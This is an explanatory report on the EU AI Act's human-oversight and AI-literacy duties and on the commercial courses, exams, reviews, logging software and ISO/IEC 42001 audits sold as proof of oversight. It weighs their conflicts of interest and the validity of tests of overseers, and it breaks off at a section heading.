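# Conflicts of interest in commercial tools that certify human oversight of AI

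## What the law asks of people who oversee AI

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors an AI system in use and can override or stop it. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation in force since 1 August 2024, requires this oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, and organisations using those systems must assign it to competent people. Firms have responded by selling courses, exams, reviews and monitoring software as evidence that the people are competent or that the oversight works. The organisation that wants the evidence usually chooses and pays the seller, which gives the seller a reason to please it. Outsiders have no agreed measure for telling sound evidence from poor.

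A hypothetical recruiter works for a company that receives several hundred applications for each opening. Software ranks the applicants, and she invites the top twenty to interview. If the software ranks a strong candidate 140th because of a two-year gap in employment, she should be able to notice this and add the candidate to the interview list. A training firm offers her employer a half-day course that ends with a multiple-choice quiz, and a certificate stating that she is qualified to oversee AI under the AI Act. The rules that would govern this case do not mention a certificate of this kind.

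Those rules divide the legal duties between two organisations, the provider and the deployer. Both terms are defined in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. Here the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The recruiter is an overseer, the person who monitors and overrides the system. The legal duties fall on the two companies, not on her.

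A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists eight sensitive areas of use, including biometrics, education and employment, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. Systems in the Annex III areas are exempt if they pose no significant risk of harm. The provider makes that judgement itself but has to document it.

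### Five abilities and four conditions

Article 14 is a design rule for providers. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 then sets out what the overseer must be in a position to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

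1. understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what an automated system produces;
3. interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available;
4. decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
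5. intervene in the system's operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

These abilities are very different things to prove. An inspector can open the recruiter's software and see whether it has a stop button and a way to move a candidate up the list. But the inspector can't tell from the software whether the recruiter would spot the candidate in 140th place, because that depends on her knowledge, her habits and the time she has. The second ability is odder because the text requires only awareness of automation bias, and a person can define the bias perfectly and still accept every ranking. The quiz in the example would satisfy the wording of that item without showing whether the recruiter resists the bias.

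The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is deemed disproportionate.

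Under Article 26(2), as presented on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must ensure that the people who oversee the system have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Only competence and training are properties of the person. A recruiter who has passed every available exam still lacks authority if she needs her manager's signature to depart from the system's ranking of applicants. If she has forty seconds per applicant, she arguably lacks support, which the Act does not define. A certificate in her name cannot establish that she has either, because both depend on how her employer organises the work, and Article 26(3) expressly preserves the employer's freedom to organise it.

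The Act also sets no training hours, syllabus or pass mark for what counts as "necessary", and no share of wrong outputs that an overseer should catch. The surrounding paragraphs are more concrete. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, tell workers' representatives and affected workers before using it at the workplace, and tell applicants that such a system is being applied to them. They must also keep the system's automatic logs under their control for at least six months. If the logs record when the recruiter departed from the ranking, her employer may already have better evidence about her oversight than a quiz score.

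### When the duties start

Neither article binds anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), generally known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Annex III duties when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before they were due to start. The rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 14 and 26, now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it added Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines, so deployers can expect some official explanation of what competence involves.

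Systems on the market before the relevant date stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers further units of the same type and model. A private employer that keeps an unchanged ranking tool from 2026 could therefore go past December 2027 without any duty under Article 26, though few may do so because providers update software often. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

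The other qualification concerns products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people equally well, and in those cases it may limit the application of certain articles, including Article 14 but not Article 26. The design rule might therefore apply only in part to an AI-based medical device, while a hospital using the device would still have its full duty to assign competent overseers.

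### The general duty of AI literacy

Much of the training on sale today relates to a different provision, Article 4, which concerns AI literacy. Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers all AI systems, high-risk or not. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The original text required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff and others who operate AI on their behalf had a sufficient level of AI literacy.

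The Omnibus replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and added that no organisation has to guarantee any specific level in any individual. The European Union's legislators explained in the recitals that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, calls the new version an obligation of means, as opposed to a purely voluntary model. MuchSkills' *The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4*, a vendor's blog post, presents the change as a move from an obligation of result to one of effort. That overstates the change, because the original wording, "to their best extent", already described an obligation of effort. The Omnibus removed the word "sufficient", which had suggested that there was a level to reach.

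The European Commission's *AI Literacy* questions and answers state, "There is no need for a certificate"; an internal record of training or other guidance is enough. The same document confirms that Article 4 does not oblige organisations to measure what employees know. Another set of Commission answers rules out any obligation to use external training or external certification. The Commission also maintains a public repository of more than 40 literacy programmes, with a disclaimer that copying one does not automatically give a presumption of compliance. All of this guidance predates the Omnibus. The duty has since become lighter, so the case for needing a certificate can only have weakened.

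In its questions and answers, the Commission is stricter about Article 26, which applies to high-risk systems. It says that staff who handle such a system need enough training to handle it and to ensure human oversight, and that relying on the instructions for use is not enough. An awareness session about chatbots may therefore satisfy Article 4 for the recruiter's employer and still fall well short of Article 26. A certificate that mentions "the AI Act" without naming the article doesn't show which requirement the training meets.

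### Who assesses a high-risk system

The Act includes a formal checking procedure called conformity assessment. The term generally covers any procedure that shows whether a product, system, organisation or person meets set requirements, but the Act's definition covers only the requirements for high-risk systems in Section 2 of Chapter III. Some of these assessments need a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to carry them out and that has to meet independence rules. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out the assessment routes, but the Omnibus has since rewritten the route for products.

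| System | Who assesses it | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice, if the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| All other Annex III systems, including recruitment | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section A | Whoever the product law prescribes, in many cases a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

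A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming the system complies. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write such standards for the high-risk requirements, including one on human oversight, which is in draft. Where standards are missing, the Commission can issue its own substitute, called common specifications. While neither exists, every provider of a biometric system has to go to a notified body. The provider may choose which one, unless the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions. In those cases the market surveillance authority, the public regulator for the product, acts as the notified body.

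Manufacturers of regulated products can assess their own AI only if the product law already allows self-assessment and they have applied standards or common specifications covering all the Section 2 requirements. They do not need an outside body just because a product has an AI safety component. Self-assessment is the rule for the other Annex III areas, though the Commission can later extend the notified-body procedure to them.

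So the company that built the recruiter's ranking tool will declare its own product compliant. For the market in certificates, it matters more that even the strictest route under Article 43 checks whether a system *can* be overseen, but not whether the deployer's staff are able to oversee it. The route covers only the requirements in Section 2, which contains Article 14, the design rule. Article 26 is in Section 3.

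Private sellers fill that space, and their terms need defining. Certification is a statement by an outside body that a product, organisation or person meets set requirements. Accreditation is confirmation by a national accreditation body that a certifier is competent and impartial for a stated scope. The AI Act does not reserve the word "certificate" for accredited bodies. An employer that sends its staff on a course also gains no presumption of conformity like the one a provider gets from following a harmonised standard.

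### Why firms buy proof anyway

Some commercial sites say openly that the law requires no certificate. Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* quotes the Commission's answer and warns readers about anyone who sells a certificate as a legal requirement. Demand persists, and the first reason is fear of penalties. The compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions puts the maximum fine under Article 99 at 3% of global annual turnover, which also applies to breaches of Article 26. Article 4 is a weaker threat because, as MuchSkills notes, Article 99 does not list it as finable in its own right, although member states can attach penalties to any infringement of the Act. The European Commission expects sanctions to be more likely when there is proof that a lack of training caused an incident.

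Vendors use that last point as a sales argument. Scilife's *AI literacy in life sciences*, another vendor's blog post, argues that a gap in literacy becomes an aggravating factor when a regulator is already investigating something else, and concludes that "a training record you can produce beats a policy you can quote". This is a plausible account of how investigations go, but it is a weaker reason to buy than a buyer might think, because the employer can write such a record itself at no cost.

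The AI Act creates no right to compensation, but a person who suffers harm can sue under national law and argue that poor training was the cause. A rejected job applicant's lawyer, for example, would ask what the recruiter knew and who had checked. An outside certificate looks better in court than the employer's own word, but it may lose that advantage once someone asks how the certifier reached its view.

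Customers may also ask for evidence of compliance. The Commission says that whether service providers should have to demonstrate AI literacy by contract depends on the system and the risk, which leaves buyers free to demand it. *A European Investment Fund Just Asked for Your AI Credit Assessment Tool's*, an article by the vendor Complizo, describes a fund asking which Article 43 route the maker of a credit tool has followed. The scenario is marketing and isn't evidence of how often funds ask, but it illustrates a difficulty the law creates for sellers of Annex III systems. If the tool scores people's creditworthiness, the correct answer is that the provider alone assessed it, but a sales team would rather send a document from a third party.

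Buyers get little help in judging such documents. In *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, a policy brief from the think tank interface, Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026) describe AI literacy training as "unaccredited by design", because the Commission requires no certificate and does not treat completing a course as evidence of compliance. They found no published evidence that any programme, public or private, achieves what Article 4 calls for, and they think the market rewards sellers for the appearance of compliance, whether or not anyone checks what participants learned. They want people who oversee high-risk systems to have a documented assessment of competence, repeated at least once a year or when the system changes. They advise against introducing certification for now because, they say, nobody has yet validated a way to measure the learning it would certify.

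## The products sold as proof of human oversight

The recruiter's employer can choose from six kinds of oversight tools, products that firms sell as evidence that overseers are competent or that oversight works. Courses, exams and staff assessments produce evidence about a person. Reviews and logging software produce evidence about a workflow, the steps people and software take to reach a decision. Certification of a management system produces evidence about an organisation.

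| Kind of tool | What the customer supplies | What the seller does | What comes out | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course with a certificate | Staff time | Teaches, often with a quiz at the end | Certificate of attendance or completion | Employer |
| Exam or professional credential | A candidate | Sets and marks the exam | Personal credential | Candidate or employer |
| Staff assessment | Employees or job applicants | Tests and scores them | Individual scores and records | Employer |
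| Review of oversight | Documents, logs, access to staff | Judges them against its own criteria | Score, list of gaps or certificate | The firm under review |
| Logging software | AI outputs and human reviewers | Records approvals and overrides | Audit trail | The firm whose decisions it records |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Policies, records, access to staff | Audits the management system | Certificate for the organisation | The organisation under audit |

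Most of the product details below come from the sellers' own pages, which are good evidence of what a firm offers and claims, but not of how many customers it has or whether the product works.

### Evidence about a person

Courses are the cheapest of the six. Dyonix's *AI Training Store* offers a 25-minute introduction to the AI Act for €26 before tax, with an attendance certificate and no exam. The company asks visitors whether they and their team have "the required certifications", although the Commission requires no certificate for AI literacy. Copilot Academy's *AI Literacy Course* lasts an hour and costs €49 a person. The seller says an employer can then show that its staff have the required knowledge, "with a certificate as proof". The course is for everyone from the front desk to the boardroom, so it can hardly cover the ranking tool that the recruiter uses.

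Compliance Kit's *AI Literacy E-Learning* costs a one-time fee of €390 for any number of employees. The buyer gets 40 slides, a quiz with a pool of 50 questions and a printable certificate that the seller calls "audit-ready", all in a single HTML file that the employer can run offline. The employer therefore administers the quiz itself, and the certificate is closer to an internal training record than to an outside check. That may be enough for Article 4, where the Commission accepts internal records. At list prices, a firm with 500 staff would pay €24,500 for Copilot Academy's course and €390 for Compliance Kit's, and the Act contains no standard for judging whether the more expensive certificate is worth more.

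At least one seller, Open Learning AI, claims less. It charges a founding price of €399 a year and tells customers that its training is "not an official EU certification" and that they remain responsible for their own compliance.

Tonex's *Certified Human-AI Oversight Professional (CHAIOP) Certification Program* has the course name closest to the overseer's job. It lasts two days and ends in an exam with multiple-choice, true/false, short-answer and scenario questions and a 70% pass mark. Only one of its six modules concerns human-AI collaboration and oversight. The others cover governance, security risks, compliance, auditing and strategy. Tonex aims the course at cybersecurity, risk, compliance and IT staff, not at people such as recruiters who handle rankings all day. The course page lists no price or accreditation and cites no validation study. NICCS's *Certified Human-AI Oversight Professional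 (CHAIOP)*, an entry in a US government training catalogue, lists no prerequisites. It also carries a notice that the catalogue does not own the course, which is important because a buyer could easily mistake a government listing for an endorsement.

Some certifiers use the word "certified" more narrowly. PECB's *Candidate Handbook Certified Artificial Intelligence Professional* reserves it for people who hold a credential under ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify persons. Someone who has completed a certificate programme is a "certificate holder" and is not certified or licensed, a distinction few employers are likely to know.

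Professional credentials require more of the candidate. The best documented is the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. IAPP's *AIGP Exam* costs $799, or $649 for members, and has 100 questions to answer in two and three-quarter hours. Holders renew every two years by earning 20 continuing education credits and paying a maintenance fee, which membership covers. Renewal does not require a second exam.

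IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of study. All the questions are multiple choice, and some are based on case studies. One sample question asks when an AI system is explainable, with the options "understandable to", "disclosed to", "designed by" and "documented by" human beings. IAPP says in one passage that the credential exhibits "a fundamental understanding of AI governance", and in another that holders have shown they can deploy AI in a way that reduces risk and "ensures safety and trust". The exam format fits the first, more modest description much better, since a candidate can pass without ever dealing with a live system that has gone wrong. Neither the exam page nor the study guide cites a study comparing scores with performance at work.

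IAPP also sells preparation courses. According to IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook*, separate groups of experts developed the training and the exam. IAPP's *Certification* page lists four privacy credentials that the US accreditation body ANAB has accredited under ISO/IEC 17024, and the AIGP is not among them.

A competing exam, iSQI's *A4Q AI Compliance (EU AI Act)*, has a pass mark of 65%, or 26 correct answers, and iSQI markets it to anyone involved in AI "governance, compliance, or oversight". This groups people who write oversight policy with people who have to catch a wrong ranking, though their jobs have little in common. TRECCERT announced ANAB accreditation for two personal credentials in AI, but these are for people who implement or audit the management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001, not for overseers.

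Staff assessments test people but don't necessarily teach them anything. Bryq sells tests to employers for use on applicants and current staff. In its *EU AI Act* guide, it argues that people overrate their understanding of AI, so employers should show them actual AI results and ask them to spot the problem. This is closer to an overseer's work than answering a question about definitions. Bryq promises "documented, auditable evidence" from each round of testing, but acknowledges in the same guide that the law prescribes no exam or certification.

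The test takes 15 minutes and gives a score from 0 to 100. Bryq advertises it as a "defensible, validated measure" and says that occupational psychologists validated its five dimensions. But Bryq's *How to Assess AI Fluency in Hiring* says that the company has not yet published criterion-validity results, which would show whether people with higher scores do better on the job, and has committed to a study within 12 months of launch. Both statements can be true if "validated" means that experts approved the content, but an employer reading the advertisement would probably take it to mean more than that. The test also requires no knowledge of a particular role, so it is easy to use across a company but can't show whether a recruiter would recognise a strong candidate in 140th place.

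### Evidence about a workflow

Unlike a personal certificate, a review of oversight can assess conditions that the employer controls, such as the recruiter's authority and time. Quintant's *Human Oversight Effectiveness Review* assesses whether reviewers have "sufficient information, authority, and time to meaningfully intervene". Quintant's customer receives an "oversight effectiveness score", a list of steps where oversight exists in name only, and an assessment against Article 14. These are good questions to ask, but Quintant's page gives no price, scoring method, accreditation or validation study, so an outsider who sees only the score cannot interpret it.

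FP Certified is a scheme for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Agent Certified, the site that promotes the scheme, describes seven dimensions with a total weight of 100, two of which concern human oversight. Governance (weight 16) covers named responsibilities, training records and escalation. The "autonomy envelope" (weight 14) covers what the agent may do without approval and whether the override works. A firm fails the assessment if it has a written override procedure but no evidence that the procedure has been tested or used, a stricter rule than most training certificates imply.

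Agent Certified says assessors rank the evidence in four tiers, from strongest to weakest: operational records such as logs of anomalies and overrides, training records, tests of the stop mechanism, and written policies. Elsewhere on the same page, it puts tests of the mechanism among the strongest evidence, above training records. What counts as a record matters more than the ranking. For training, the advice to firms is to brief the overseers and "Keep a record of who was briefed and when." To test the override, someone presses the button and records that the agent stopped. This shows that the button works, but not that the overseer would know when to press it.

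The scheme's list of the five abilities in Article 14 also differs from the law. Agent Certified counts understanding the system and monitoring it as two abilities, where the official text combines them, and leaves out awareness of automation bias. A firm could satisfy every item on the list without anyone having mentioned automation bias. Agent Certified nevertheless says that the assessment gives insurers "independent evidence" of the quality of oversight and supports better access to cover. It names no insurer that has accepted a certificate on those terms.

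Adding the missing item would only partly solve the problem. One example of a possible checklist item in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) is that the overseer "has been made aware" of a tendency to trust AI too much. According to the paper, such checklists offer a simple way to establish compliance but may fall short of the Act's broader aim of reducing risk.

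Some consultancies build the oversight that they later assess. Advisori's *Human Oversight Under the EU AI Act* sets out five phases, in which the firm assesses the client's systems, designs the oversight, implements the interfaces, trains the overseers and validates the result. In the last phase, Advisori is therefore checking its own work, though a client may find it convenient to use one firm for everything. The firm also advertises alignment with the draft European standard for human oversight.

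Logging software produces evidence of oversight continuously. Adjudon's *EU AI Act Compliance* page describes software that gives each AI output a confidence score and holds any output that scores below a threshold or triggers a policy rule. A human reviewer then approves, rejects or escalates the case "with one click", and the software records the reviewer's identity, reasons and time. It also computes a hash for each log entry, a short code derived from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone later alters an entry, the hashes no longer match, and an auditor can see where the mismatch begins. Adjudon's *Pricing* page lists the review queue in the €899-a-month plan but not in the €299 plan.

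The hash chain is useful evidence that nobody has edited the record, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer paid attention, because a careless reviewer's click looks the same as a careful one's. The reviewer also sees only the cases the software holds back, and the customer sets the threshold for that. If the recruitment software is confident in placing the strong candidate 140th, and no policy rule applies, the case never reaches the recruiter. The log would then show human oversight of every case in the queue but contain no human decision about that candidate.

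Adjudon tells engineers that it can satisfy Articles 13 and 14 "at the code level". It is more careful in its technical documentation, *EU AI Act for Annex III deployers*, where it says that the deployer has to assign reviewers and act on the review queue, and that customers should not expect a "one-click EU AI Act compliance pack". But the documentation goes too far in placing the high-risk requirements on the deployer, since Article 14 binds the provider.

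People in the trade have noticed the weakness of approval logs. Phiri, who opened the discussion *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026) on a European Commission forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later the hospital can show that the override happened, but it may be unable to show what was on the clinician's screen, which version of the model produced the recommendation, or whether there was still time to intervene. Royce Priem replied that some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision, so no later paperwork can recover them. ArkForge's *The HITL Compliance Trap* calls the ordinary log "self-attestation", because the application that needs the approval also writes the record of it. ArkForge has an obvious interest in this criticism, since it sells an alternative that records what the reviewer was shown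 and for how long. The criticism is still correct, though even a perfect record of what was on the screen would not show whether the reviewer read it.

### Evidence about an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. According to Inside Public Accounting's *Aprio Earns Accreditation for AI Governance Certification* (2026), the standard sets requirements for creating, maintaining and improving such a system, and organisations that develop, deploy or use AI can be certified. Aprio (2026), a US accounting and advisory firm, has held ANAB accreditation to certify against the standard since 24 April 2026. DEKRA (2025), a testing and certification company, announced the same accreditation in November 2025.

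Accreditation is an advantage over most of the products above, but here it covers only the auditing of management systems. DEKRA says that certification helps customers demonstrate "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI from design through deployment", a claim that goes beyond procedures to the results of following them. An auditor could establish that the recruiter's employer has a procedure for choosing and training overseers and reviews it every year. The recruiter's decisions could still be poor, and a management-system audit isn't designed to measure them.

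### When one kind of evidence stands in for another

Suppose the employer holds all three kinds of evidence. The recruiter has passed a respected exam, the software has logged her approval of every shortlist, and the company has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A rejected applicant sues. The recruiter's exam result shows that she knew the rules in general, the log shows that she clicked to approve the shortlists, and the certificate shows that the company had procedures. She could still have approved each one in a few seconds because her manager measured her on speed. The documents don't prove that she could have caught the error, because none of them comes from a test of whether she could.

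Several sellers encourage this kind of substitution. Copilot Academy presents individuals' certificates as evidence about the whole organisation. Armadillo, another logging product, is a clearer case. Its *Can you prove a human reviewed that AI recommendation?* promises an audit trail "ready for regulators" and proof that people can and do override AI. Yet most of the process it describes is for deciding whether a company should adopt an AI tool, with reviews by IT security, legal and finance, and automatic approval for tools that pose little risk. A record that three departments approved the ranking software in March doesn't show who checked its rankings in June. OneTrust, a larger vendor, sells a similar process in *Governance Workflows*, from the first request for a system to an "audit-ready evidence package", but calls it AI governance, which is a fairer label.

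The same confusion makes the market hard to measure. A sound figure would have to separate oversight tools from general AI training and governance software, and many products belong to more than one of these categories. Company accounts do not help much. Inside Public Accounting puts Aprio's net revenue at $681.3 million, but that covers the whole firm, and the share from AI certification could be tiny. The list prices quoted here range from €26 for one person to €899 a month for a company, but they do not show the size of the market.

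### What an outside review can find

The sellers have a case, and Abhishek Sharma, founder of the consultancy Move78 International, makes it well in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. He draws on readiness assessments of about a dozen organisations. He found that teams would spend weeks debating whether they were a provider or a deployer and then stop. Asked to name every AI system in use, they listed three or four obvious ones, until someone from human resources mentioned a screening tool in a pilot. He kept finding the same five gaps: no inventory of systems, no written reason for classifying them as high-risk or not, no proper record of who oversees what, no proof that the relevant logs were kept, and no plan for when a system misbehaves.

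Clients tended to show Sharma an organisation chart as evidence of oversight. He wanted a named reviewer, the limits of that person's authority, the events that should trigger an intervention, and a route for escalation. He also warns that a vendor's certifications do not replace the deployer's own evidence. A dozen clients of one consultant are a small, self-selected sample, and the gaps are mostly in documentation, so they are weak evidence of how well anyone oversees AI. Still, a small firm without a compliance department would plausibly miss them.

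Such a firm can get some of this help free. Sharma himself recommends the practical guides from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, which include a *Human Oversight Guideline*. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, has published a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Agent Liability's *AI Act Readiness Scorecard* (2026) has 25 questions for a firm to answer about itself, and one of the five on oversight is whether overseers can stop or override a system without senior approval. That question would reveal that the recruiter needs her manager's signature, which none of the personal certificates could do. But nobody verifies the answers, and a firm that doesn't know about its own screening pilot will answer wrongly in good faith, so it may be worth paying an outsider to keep asking.

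A client can confirm most of what such an outsider finds. Once Sharma has pointed out a screening tool missing from the inventory, the client can check whether the tool exists, and his fee doesn't affect the answer. A favourable score is harder to check, because the client and anyone the client shows it to have to trust that the reviewer looked properly and would have reported a problem.

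## What a test of an overseer would have to measure

An examiner can test directly whether the recruiter would notice a strong candidate in 140th place by giving her rankings that contain known mistakes and counting how many she finds. These mistakes, placed among real or realistic cases, are called seeded errors. The test also has to measure whether she leaves correct rankings alone, because a recruiter who distrusted every ranking would find all the mistakes but make the software useless.

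Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing how overseers detect errors with signal detection theory, a model of how people tell a signal from background noise. They distinguish sensitivity, how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, how readily the person reports an error on a given amount of evidence. A nervous recruiter may reject many more rankings than a relaxed one, even if both are equally good at telling sound rankings from faulty ones.

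### Catching errors without rejecting everything

The calculation starts from two rates. The detection rate, *H*, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer catches. The false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of right outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard formulas for sensitivity (*d'*) and response bias (*c*):

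*d'* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A *d'* of zero means the person rejects right and wrong outputs equally often, and a higher value means better discrimination. A positive *c* means the person is reluctant to reject outputs, and a negative *c* means they reject them readily.

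Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and three people oversee it.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (*H*) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| False alarm rate (*F*) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Wrong outputs caught, of 20 | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| Right outputs rejected, of 980 | 196 | 49 | 0 |
| Correct decisions | 80.0% | 94.1% | 98.0% |
| Sensitivity (*d'*) | 1.68 | 1.64 | undefined |
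| Response bias (*c*) | 0 | 0.82 | undefined |

A test scored on raw accuracy would rank the person who approves everything first and Overseer A, who catches the most errors, last. Nearly all the outputs are right, so the easiest way to score well is to approve them.

The table also shows that A and B are almost equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but they differ in how much evidence they want before rejecting an output. A course in spotting errors would therefore do little for B, who would gain more from clear instructions about when to act on a suspicion.

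Whether an employer should prefer A or B depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A catches six more errors than B but rejects 147 more correct outputs, so A is better only if missing an error is more than 24.5 times as bad as a false alarm. B is better than approving everything once that ratio passes 4.9. The ratio could be far above 24.5 in cancer screening. Nobody has agreed on a figure for recruitment, and a certifier that sets a pass mark there is implicitly choosing one.

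A test that scored only the errors caught would reward rejecting too much, the opposite of the problem with raw accuracy. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a checker who faces no limit on false alarms or penalty for them can detect every error by rejecting everything. Peh and colleagues recommend putting true but surprising statements next to the errors and requiring candidates to correct the errors and leave the true statements alone.

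The proportion of wrong outputs in the test also matters. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold for rejecting an output, which multiplies the ratio of right to wrong outputs by the relative seriousness of the two mistakes. The ratio of right to wrong outputs is 49 in the example (980 to 20), but 1 in an exam where half the cases are wrong. A candidate who used a threshold suited to that exam at work would reject far too many outputs. An exam full of errors can estimate sensitivity, but it is a poor guide to how readily the person will intervene on an ordinary day.

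A certifier could publish a misleading sensitivity figure in good faith. The formulas break down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, and a common correction adds half a case to each count and one to each total. For the 1,000 outputs above, this correction would give the person who approves everything a sensitivity of 1.3, not far below A and B. The figure should be zero, and it would be if there were equal numbers of right and wrong cases.

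All of these numbers depend on the examiner knowing which outputs are wrong. This is easy to establish when the software misreads a date, but hard when it may have ranked someone unfairly. Langer and colleagues extend their account to unfairness but note that the examiner first has to choose a standard of fairness. If the software marked the candidate down for a two-year gap in employment, two experts could disagree about whether 140th place was an error.

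### Checklists and experiments

Most evidence about oversight does not come from tests of this kind. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* places the options on a scale from checklists to empirical tests. An auditor using a checklist confirms, for example, that the overseer has had training and that there is a stop button. This is quick, but no list can cover every relevant skill and working condition, and it is unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check.

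In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the system accurately. The recruiter, for example, might spend an afternoon reviewing rankings that contain planted errors. The firm would need people who know how to run such studies, and it might have to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. Results from one workplace may not apply in another, and reliable conclusions often require several studies.

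The paper suggests combining the two, with an empirical test only where the checklist gives no clear result. That would save money, but a firm with complete paperwork would get a clear result from the checklist and never be tested, even if its overseers approve everything.

Specialists who translate the AI Act into checks also lean towards paperwork for human oversight. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides verification methods into controls, such as documentation and safeguards, and tests, which measure behaviour. All seven of its methods for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over the system at any time. For technical robustness, five of the seven methods are tests. The paper does not present the mapping as exhaustive, but an assessor who followed it would test how the software performs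 under stress without testing how the person overseeing it does.

*How to Test for Compliance* warns that without concrete criteria, almost any arrangement could count as legally compliant, and a firm could later defend whatever it had done as the best available option.

### What makes a test valid

Validity is the degree to which evidence shows that a test measures what its seller says it measures. Three kinds are relevant here.

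A test has content validity if its questions cover the job. An exam on the articles of the AI Act has little content validity for a recruiter, whose job is to judge rankings. A test has criterion validity if its scores agree with a separate, trusted measure of the same ability, such as the share of deliberately planted errors the recruiter catches in her own software. It has predictive validity, a form of criterion validity, if people who score well today catch more errors next year. The published evidence for Bryq's staff test so far covers only content validity.

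Peh and colleagues add that validity belongs to a particular use of the scores, not to the test itself. A quiz may be a valid measure of whether staff remember a course but not of whether they can oversee a high-risk system.

A test must also be reliable, meaning that the same person would get a similar result on another day, with another version of the test or from another examiner. If the recruiter scores 72% on Monday but could as easily have scored 66%, whether they reach a 70% pass mark depends partly on chance.

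A newer threat to validity is that candidates can get answers from an AI assistant. Peh and colleagues model this by treating the assistant's success rate as a floor on the candidate's chance of passing. If an assistant passes a question half the time, and a candidate has a 40% chance of passing it unaided, the candidate's chance rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%. A candidate with no skill passes half the time. For candidates whose ability matches the question's difficulty, the question gives a third of the information it would give without the assistant.

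When Peh and colleagues gave a current commercial model a source document and a draft containing errors, it corrected every error in each of 15 runs on two tasks. An online test of error detection that a candidate takes alone at home could therefore measure the chatbot's ability rather than the candidate's. Safeguards such as follow-up questions with the assistant switched off help. When they added such safeguards, only one of 155 simulated attempts that simply copied the assistant's work reached the passing standard.

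The researchers work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing the test as a commercial product, and they are unusually open about what they have not shown. Their evidence comes from simulations and supports how the test scores a candidate's work and where it sets the pass mark. Employers would most want to know how scores compare with supervisors' judgements of real work, but the researchers have not yet made that comparison.

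### What tests of AI knowledge show

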